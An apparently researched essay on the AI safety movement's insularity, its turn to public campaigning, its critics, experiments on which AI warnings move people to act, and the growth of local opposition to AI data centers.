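AI safety has the conditions for this effect. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said people outside universities gave him several reasons for not publishing in standard venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. But no one has shown that discussion made members more extreme. More engaged respondents in the 2024 survey gave AI risk a higher priority, though they may have become engaged because they were already worried. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they joined.

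The evidence is firmer that AI safety researchers are separate from researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination by algorithms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. If two fields of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about half. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The study leaves out forum posts, and its safety category is broad enough to include engineers with no tie to effective altruism, so it can't measure how far advocates are from the general public.

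### Who the members are and what they put first

The charge of detachment is largely correct when it comes to membership. Among the roughly 2,000 people who took the 2024 survey, 69% were men, 75% were white and the median age was 31. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. About 46% were vegetarian or vegan, compared with around 5% of Americans in a 2023 Gallup poll. Politically, 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right, while 37% of Americans called themselves conservative in Gallup's 2024 surveys.

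The respondents volunteered, many live outside the United States, and plenty of AI safety advocates are not effective altruists. Even so, errors in the sample would have to be enormous for the community to be representative of the country. The shortage of conservatives is probably the most serious problem politically, because few people in the community know from experience what would persuade a Republican legislator.

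Priorities are harder to compare because the surveys asked different questions. In the midterm polls, voters named their top issue, and hardly any named AI. Effective altruists rated a list of causes and could rate several highly. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top cause, and the same share gave global health and poverty a high rating. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 35% to causes that chiefly concern the long-term future and 37% to helping people in the near term.

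Less engaged members of the movement put more emphasis on climate change, global health and poverty, and those who defer to mainstream experts give AI a lower priority. The most committed members, who are also the most likely to work full-time on the movement's causes, are therefore the furthest from ordinary opinion.

AI safety advocates also differed from the public about which effects of AI deserved attention. For a truck driver who expects a machine to replace him, the main harm is losing his job. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun recalls telling AI safety people in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on jobs. One replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms."

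### Why many preferred to work quietly

The community's strategy also set it apart from the wider public. In the 2024 survey, the most common career routes to doing good were research, at 18.5%, and earning money to give away, at 15%. Coefficient's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that historically worked "mostly behind the scenes".

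Advocates had sensible reasons for this inside strategy. A handful of companies were building the most powerful systems, so a few hundred well-placed people might matter more than a million signatures. Many members also feared that publicity would draw more people into building such systems. Sam Altman gave them some reason to think so in 2023, when he credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in human-level AI and helping DeepMind get funding. In a LessWrong discussion of *Expanding the number of people aware of (and ideally, working on) the alignment problem*, one participant was happy for members to talk to close friends but urged them to be "very hesitant" about approaching the wider public. Others expected a mass campaign to reduce a difficult subject to slogans or turn it into a partisan fight.

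These worries became public in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organized a debate on the movement's online forum about whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that safety work depends on experiments with advanced models, so a pause would slow the work it was supposed to protect. Belrose also argued that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance abruptly when it ended, and that a pause in only some countries would move development to places with weaker rules. Belrose opposed a worldwide pause too, because a global government strong enough to enforce it might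 become a permanent tyranny.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, argued for an outside strategy, seeking influence through public campaigns, protest and votes. Elmore thought the community had neglected public advocacy largely because it was unfamiliar, and that outside pressure would strengthen the people working inside. Elmore's post interested the forum's readers, and in the list of posts on the *AI Pause Debate (2023)* it has 263 points, slightly more than West's announcement of the debate. Readers give points to posts they find useful as well as those they think are correct, so the score doesn't show that most of them agreed.

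The debate over whether to involve the public is evidence that AI safety advocates did not all think alike. But it took place among insiders, and most of the objections concerned consequences that only specialists could assess, so no one had to find out what ordinary people thought of a pause in AI development.

### The turn to public campaigning

Some advocates had gone public by then. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed, including the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as the introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week* noted, but no leading company paused.

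In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, which was easy because the statement didn't commit them to anything specific. The public took that year's letters more seriously than some advocates had expected. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a Rethink Priorities survey in which 59% of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States supported them.

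The statements drew governments' attention, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. But influence with officials proved easy to reverse. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the second Trump administration took office hostile to AI regulation. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early in that administration, argued that further efforts to persuade researchers and officials had almost no value. It said those who cared had already made up their minds, which, if true, left the public as the main audience.

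In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The signers included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. The 2023 letter had mainly addressed AI companies, but this statement made public consent a condition of going ahead. That was a large change for a community that had long considered the subject too technical for the public.

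ControlAI, a London nonprofit, combined the two strategies. Its staff met British lawmakers privately, as lobbyists do, but spoke plainly about extinction and asked them to publicly support binding rules. A team of three won the support of more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties. This is good evidence against the old fear that politicians would stop listening if they heard frank talk of extinction, at least for politicians who have time for a briefing. It is weaker evidence of political power, because lawmakers risked little by adding their names and the government's promised AI bill was still stalled in 2026. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the same warnings persuade ordinary people.

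### The critics and the replies

AI ethics researchers were among the first to object. The scholar Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". A more common complaint is that speculation about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI already harms. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson pointed out in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products.

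The complaint is plausible for research budgets, which are limited. It is less convincing for public attention, since Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in experiments that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field has expanded into governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to these critics.

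Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue, more harshly, that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics by way of transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their account. The connection to transhumanism is real, and LessWrong still hosts posts on the subject. But the origins of a belief don't determine whether it is true, and Bengio came to fear advanced AI after a career in mainstream computer science. *Whose Safety?* is more persuasive when it objects that AI companies wrote their own policies on catastrophic risk without democratic deliberation, even though everyone bears the risks those policies cover. Advocates who avoided the public had no good way to find out which risks other people would accept.

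Critics on the left focus on wealth. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the scholars Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications. Others say that warnings about all-powerful AI are good advertising for the companies that sell it. The advertising charge fits an executive who signed the extinction statement and kept building AI, but not a PauseAI volunteer who wants that executive to stop.

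The left accused the safety community of serving the AI industry, while some Trump officials accused it of holding the industry back. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, dismissed "doomer narratives" and accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Both sides could point to real examples, because the community included company employees as well as people who wanted to shut the companies down.

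In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which is funded by billionaires, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through an organization called Horizon. Open Philanthropy had disclosed its grants, and AI companies also spend heavily to influence Washington. Still, a voter could fairly ask why one donor's concerns should get so much staff time in Congress. An organization with many paying members could have answered that it spoke for them, but the safety community relied on donors.

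### How a closed group can keep a cause alive

Insularity can also have advantages, as the sociologist Verta Taylor showed in a 1989 study of the American women's movement. She found that the National Woman's Party had kept the movement going between 1920, when women won the vote, and its revival in the 1960s, a period when historians had often assumed it was dead. The party was small, centralized and exclusive. Its members were mostly white, educated and well-off, and some lived together at its Washington headquarters. The members devoted themselves to the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes, when hardly anyone else was interested.

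Taylor called this condition abeyance. A movement in abeyance can't win much, but it preserves its activist network, goals, tactics, and shared identity for a later generation to use. Some party members joined the National Organization for Women soon after its founding in 1966. The organization adopted the amendment as a goal in 1967, and Congress passed it in 1972, but too few states ratified it.

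The safety community similarly prepared before ChatGPT. When governments suddenly wanted advice in 2023, it had trained researchers, draft policies and people who had spent years on the question. A group with ordinary opinions would probably not have prepared. The safety community was also right to take rapid progress seriously. Berger, who had doubted that AI would advance so quickly, concedes in the letter that people who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Their accuracy doesn't prove that they are right about extinction, but it makes them harder to dismiss as a group that talked itself into a fantasy.

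The parallel is imperfect because the suffragists were preserving a mass movement they had once led, and AI safety advocates never had one. Taylor's case also shows that exclusiveness can make it harder to win allies. Many union women opposed the Equal Rights Amendment for decades because they feared losing laws that protected female workers, and a party of well-off women was badly placed to persuade them. AI safety advocates face a similar difficulty with unions and artists, who have their own reasons to distrust people with friends at OpenAI.

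### Whether the public has moved toward the advocates

Most Americans now share the advocates' wish for AI to slow down. Pew recorded a jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included both the pause letter and the extinction statement. ChatGPT also spread rapidly in those months and the Hollywood strikes began, so the timing can't show which of these events changed people's minds.

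Sun believes the wider backlash has other causes. She defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it see out-of-touch billionaires forcing a technology on everyone else, and they don't much care whether a chatbot is useful. Unions, environmentalists and social conservatives have also linked AI to goals they already had. Sanders, for example, presents it as a new reason for public health insurance and a tax on billionaires. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sun described a belief in the AI industry that anyone without shares in a leading company will end up powerless. She said most people can't avoid this by getting a job at OpenAI.

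Reactions to the Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home in April 2026 support her distinction. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety insiders condemned the attack, while some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated it. The suspect doesn't fit neatly into either group, since he had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's online chat.

Sun's account probably explains more of the public's anger than the persuasion account does, since few of the groups opposing AI are mainly worried about extinction. But the two explanations overlap, because the advocates' ideas also reached the public through the industry. Sun describes a viral video by Sanders that is mostly AI executives talking about lost jobs and AI escaping human control. Some of those executives had learned from the safety community to think about runaway AI.

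The difference in motives would matter most if politicians offered a compromise. Sun thinks a peaceful outcome requires a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and redistributes the gains from AI. A law that protected wages and taxed AI profits might satisfy many populists while still allowing companies to build more powerful systems. Most AI safety advocates would think such a law failed to address the main danger.

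## Which warnings about AI persuade people to act

Once AI safety advocates decided to address the public, they had to choose which danger to talk about first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to warn their audiences that AI could wipe out humanity. Other advocates would have told them to talk about jobs or children instead. Several experiments bear on who is right, but most of them don't measure whether people act.

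### Concern, support and action

A message about AI can make people more worried, make them favor a law, or get them to act, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the next. A father who reads about a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide may become very worried but decide only to check his son's phone. His neighbor may want a law but never mention it to a legislator.

Tabi Ward's honours thesis, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, measured concern but not action. Ward had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but those that followed a victim raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story described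 the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future.

Making people more worried about AI may not change what they want from government. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

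Agreement with a warning is also a poor predictor of action. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. AI safety protests still stayed small.

### A British trial of eleven harms

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, published *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* The lab compared eleven harms from AI in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers also offered them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed. The lab had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

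Environmental harms ranked highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, with a score of 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The top score of 100 suggests that the lab scaled the results against the leading harm. If so, the scores show how the harms rank and roughly how far apart they are, but they don't mean that 14% of people would act on extinction or that environmental harms moved seven times as many people.

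The sample also limits how finely the trial can rank harms. If the lab divided participants evenly, about 315 people read about each harm. If a quarter of each group would have signed the petition whatever they read, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly seven percentage points between two groups. The difference in scores between the environment and extinction is probably real, but harms with similar scores could easily swap ranks in a second trial.

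Of the emotions measured, including anxiety, only anger predicted action. People were also more willing to act if they felt the harm was happening now or cared about others it might hurt. Campaigners should be careful with the finding about anger, because the lab randomly assigned reading matter but could not assign emotions, and people already inclined to act may be quicker to anger. Menon and Zhang did vary how soon AI was supposed to arrive, and it made little difference.

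Extinction scored low as a warning, and even worry that AI might wipe out humanity grew more among participants who read about its use in war than among those who read about extinction. People can picture a war, and it shows how AI might kill a great many of them. Ward's nerve-agent story may have worked for the same reason.

The petition makes this trial better evidence than a survey of intentions, since signing is a real act. But it is also about the easiest political act there is, especially for someone already at a screen who has just read about the problem. The trial cannot show whether the signers would go to a meeting the following month. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, acknowledged that messages might work in controlled settings but not in real campaigns. The news at the time also matters. The trial coincided with a scandal over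 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, producing fake nude images, and anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers in the week when coverage was heaviest.

The environmental result is the easiest to believe because residents have packed hearings about data centers without prompting from researchers. But the participants were British, and Americans' reasons for fighting a particular data center may have little to do with AI.

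### An American test that put jobs first

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

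In maximum difference scaling, respondents choose the best and worst messages from a set, so they can't rate every message highly. A message chosen as best and worst equally often scores about zero. The message about jobs scored highest, followed by the one about children. The message about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

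A serious limitation of the design is that one theme has to finish first even if none would move people, and another has to finish last even if all six would. There was also no control group. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only judged which of four sentences was most compelling and didn't have to take any action. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. This gives them a stake in the approach they recommend, but also a reason to want accurate results.

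Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably change its average. Without one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, the mental health theme would have scored zero instead of below zero. A differently worded warning about extinction might also have done better, though probably not well enough to overtake warnings about jobs.

Both studies put extinction at or near the bottom, and because they used different methods in different countries, that result deserves some confidence. They disagree about jobs, which came first in the American test but scored in the middle in the British trial. The American focus groups may explain the difference. People cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing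 to control AI might have picked a jobs message as the most compelling without acting on it. If this is right, polls and message tests will make jobs look like a better organizing issue than they are, at least until a union or a candidate offers workers something to do.

Messages about children look more promising in the American data. Scores for the three messages on this theme varied least, so the wording mattered less, and the theme ranked second even among people without children. The British trial's score of 38 for relationships doesn't contradict this, because that category was not specifically about children.

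### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether such narratives distract people, as critics complain. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

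Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

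Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, but it shows that these warnings can concern people, even if few of them then act. This contradicts a headline in *AI PANIC*, a newsletter by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, that cited the British trial as evidence that doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilize the public.

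The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would support the critics. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
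| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive. The exception, the drop of 0.42 in the second study, falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and critics could reasonably point to it. But it disappeared in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them about every harm instead of one. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few striking results will appear by chance.

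*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, took the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That conclusion is fair for what individuals think just after reading five headlines, but the study could not test whether years of extinction coverage leave newspapers less room for other stories, or whether legislators who hold a hearing on one subject delay hearings on another. The researchers also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article does not report the result, so the study provides little evidence about what persuades people to act.

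### The dispute over leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then turn the resulting demand for action into rules that also reduce the gravest risks. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. As evidence, they cite internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023, then rose in August 2025 amid news of suicides linked to chatbots. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly recommends concrete examples of harm to communities, so that people see AI as a matter for policy.

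Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, since it threatened everyone and still produced a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that millions of them had lived through the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that the problem is more how remote the danger feels than extinction as a subject. Ward's nerve-agent story and the British result on warfare also suggest this. To settle the question, researchers would have to test vivid and abstract versions of the same warning, for both extinction and job loss.

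In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) of ControlAI says that people who advised the group to focus on "current issues" were wrong. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. But every lawmaker heard the same case, so nobody knows how many would have backed a campaign about AI and children.

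A second objection to leading with familiar harms is that they invite the wrong remedies. A reader of Transformer raised this objection to an op-ed that called for unemployed people to have more say in AI safety advocacy. The reader argued that job loss was a problem of governance, not safety. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, rejects the distinction in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026). She argues that unemployment and extinction from AI are basically one issue and would probably happen together. If Grace is right, an advocate who talks about jobs is honestly describing an early part of the same danger.

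Even so, retraining might satisfy a worker without making powerful AI any easier to control. Britain's experience with social media shows that concern about one harm can lead to wider regulation, but that the regulation can still be limited to one field. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, public attention moved from individual posts to the way companies design their platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than suicide, but it was still a law about online services.

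The experiments can't show whether an AI campaign would go further. Social Change Lab's petition called for AI regulation, so a signature from someone angry about water use counted the same as one from someone who wanted to ban superintelligence. A better test would randomly assign people different warnings and then have them choose between specific laws, such as local limits on data centers and national limits on training the most powerful systems.

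The objection about trust has less evidence for or against it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he thinks they are mistaken. He worries about organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. His article shows how opponents can use message testing against the people who commission it. But Ng is a computer scientist who wants AI to develop faster and would oppose the advocates anyway, so his reaction doesn't show how a parent or a nurse would feel. None of these experiments told participants what the campaigners themselves feared most and then checked whether participants still believed the campaigners. Advocates can reduce the risk by campaigning only on harms they actually care about and stating their larger worry when anyone asks.

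All of these studies may also underrate extinction as a recruiting message. They report how a whole sample responded on average, but a movement depends on an issue public, which may be very small. A warning that has no effect on 99 people in 100 but turns the other into a regular volunteer would rank near the bottom on average response. In a group of 315, it would produce about three volunteers, too few for a trial to distinguish from chance. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that early warnings of mortal danger moved AI safety advocates themselves, and suggest that such people are unusual.

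There may be few people left whom warnings about extinction would persuade to act. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people after nearly three years of prominent warnings of this kind. A campaign could learn more by sending different appeals to randomly chosen parts of its mailing list and counting how many people from each group still turn up six months later.

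## How local opposition to data centers became organized

By early 2026, a developer wanted to build an $8 billion data center campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, with 11 buildings and a capacity of 800 megawatts. The city owned the site, where General Motors had run an assembly plant from 1919 to 2008. According to Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American elections, opponents organized as No Janesville Data Center and proposed requiring voter approval for any project on the site costing more than $450 million. Their measure passed in November. AI safety advocates have no equivalent local measure to campaign for, because city councils don't decide whether a company may train a more powerful AI system.

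### Why a building site makes organizing easier

The Janesville campaigners knew what they stood to lose and where. The people who would be harmed lived in the same city, and many probably already knew one another. The campaigners also knew who would make the decision and had an election date to work toward. People who fear losing human control of AI have none of these advantages. They are scattered across the country, and it isn't clear which official they should call or by when.

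Olson's account of collective action also predicts more effort from people near a site. Suppose 50 households each expect to lose $20,000 in property value, and a campaign to stop the project would cost $10,000. If the campaign succeeded, a household that paid for all of it would still be $10,000 better off than if the project went ahead. Neighbors can also see who skips the public hearing, so the wish to stay on good terms with them gives residents what Olson calls a selective incentive to take part.

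### Sudden grievances and moral shocks

Communities often live near a hazard for years without protesting. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than 100,000 people temporarily left the area. Residents near the plant had organized little opposition before the accident, but protest groups soon formed in several nearby communities. In a 1981 article on the aftermath, the sociologist Edward Walsh argued that a "suddenly imposed grievance" could itself set off organizing, contrary to McCarthy and Zald's emphasis on resources.

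A shock such as a nuclear accident can partly make up for a lack of existing social ties. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists from four of the Three Mile Island groups and found that in two of the communities, activists were less likely to have been recruited through established social networks. But even after the meltdown, only a minority of people acted. Walsh and Warland surveyed the area and found that free-riding was common, as Olson would have expected.

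The groups spent years trying to stop the plant's undamaged reactor from restarting. In 1982, voters in three nearby counties opposed a restart by about two to one, but their vote wasn't binding, and federal regulators let the reactor restart in 1985. Opponents of data centers have an advantage over these groups because a city council or county board often controls the zoning.

In 1995, the sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen described a related effect, the moral shock, in which an event or piece of information outrages people enough to make them consider political action, even if they know nobody in the movement. In their survey of animal rights and antinuclear protesters, fewer of the animal rights protesters gave family, friends or earlier activism as reasons for joining, which suggests that shocking images and stories had recruited many of them as strangers. The antinuclear groups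 had relied more on people who already knew one another. In *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, Wrenn (2013) reviewed later research and concluded that distressing depictions of suffering help only sometimes.

People can join the opposition to a data center because something about the proposal shocks them or because a neighbor tells them about it. A resident with no interest in AI may be outraged to learn that local officials signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer, and can then tell neighbors. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers, reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) that anger over secret terms has contributed to restrictions on such agreements in some states. A serious AI accident might be just as shocking, but its victims could live far apart and have no local board to petition.

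### Why similar towns can react so differently

Opposition may be strong in one town and almost invisible in another where people hold the same views. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers an explanation. People's willingness to join a protest depends partly on how many others have joined, and each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be taking part before they will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 will wait for 50 others.

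Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99, meaning the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 begins, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are taking part. His example was a riot, but the arithmetic is the same for a peaceful protest.

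If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts protesting, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two others protesting. The protest ends with a single participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a pollster would find no difference between the two crowds, though a reporter might describe one as a mass uprising and the other as a lone troublemaker.

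To work out how many people in any crowd will end up protesting, let *F*(*k*) be the number of people whose threshold is *k* or lower. If *k* people are protesting now, *F*(*k*) will be protesting at the next step, and the protest stops growing when *F*(*k*) = *k*. In the original crowd, *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2 and *F*(2) = 3, so there is always one more person ready to join. In the altered crowd, *F*(1) is still 1, so the protest stops at one person.

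One outsider with a threshold of 0 would close the gap. If that person joins the altered crowd, two people are protesting, which is enough for the two people with a threshold of 2 to join, and everyone else follows. A single organizer from the next county could therefore make a large difference in one town and none in another, even when doing the same work in both.

Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A town without a protest may be full of people waiting for someone else to start one. A big turnout also doesn't prove that the people there felt more strongly than people elsewhere.

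But real people don't follow their thresholds as exactly as the people in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people usually followed their thresholds but sometimes joined early or held back. A little of this randomness made outcomes more predictable, especially in larger groups, because an early joiner could fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped the protest. This suggests that small groups are the hardest to forecast, and that one missing volunteer matters more to a village campaign than to a national one.

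Both papers study the logic of the model rather than actual protesters, and residents' thresholds would be hard to measure before a campaign starts. Still, the model is a good reason to be modest about predictions. An analyst could reasonably expect a wave of proposals to set off many local campaigns without knowing which towns they would start in. The model also suggests why public hearings are so useful to organizers. Everyone in a packed hall can see how many others came, whereas someone worrying about AI at home has to guess how many people share the concern.

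### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed count comes from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs and sells its full reports. Its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, identified at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Data Center Watch (2025) estimated that in the second quarter of 2025 alone, opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active groups reached 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026.

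Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) put the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. The pace then slowed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, and 843 groups, only ten more than before. By then Hawaii was the only state without a group. Organizing may have been reaching its limit, or developers may have begun to avoid places where they expected a fight. Still, the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that the tracker had started following that quarter.

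These dollar figures make the opposition look more powerful than it is because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. In the first summary, only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. Some of the delays might have happened without local opposition. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 could arrive late because of power supply and permits as well as protests.

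Most of the early groups formed over local concerns such as utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. By 2026, statewide organizations and national campaigners on energy, water and land use had joined them. Online campaigning also brought in people who lived far from any site. A Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, over a third of the signatures that Data Center Watch counted on the platform. Signatures from other states add publicity but put little electoral pressure on county commissioners.

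Residents of Ypsilanti, Michigan, have fought a data center that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want to build for nuclear weapons research. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two campaigners, describes a protest there by more than 100 people on August 8, 2026. Ten days later, the local board of trustees unanimously passed a six-month moratorium on expanding large electrical infrastructure. The local water board said it would not supply data centers for up to a year. Residents had persuaded these local officials, but the officials could only make the project harder, and the university confirmed that it would build.

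The same article describes an attempt to turn such fights into a national campaign. More than a thousand people took part in over 40 actions that August, including a rally of more than 300 outside the New York office of Palantir, a data analysis company. If the total was close to a thousand, most of the other actions were small. By comparison, hundreds had attended a single township hearing in Howell, Michigan, the year before. People at a hearing on one rezoning request have more to win that evening than people at a general protest against "Big Tech".

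Some local governments now restrict data centers before anyone proposes one there. In June, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, across the Minnesota border. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data center development for six months because developers had approached neighboring communities, and Independence County, Arkansas, did the same through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Towns seem to watch one another, much as people do in Granovetter's model of crowds, and moratoriums become less unusual as more towns adopt them.

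### What the polls found

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of adults surveyed in March 2026 opposed building an AI data center locally, with 48% strongly opposed and only 7% strongly in favor. Pollsters have measured strength of opinion on few other AI questions. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

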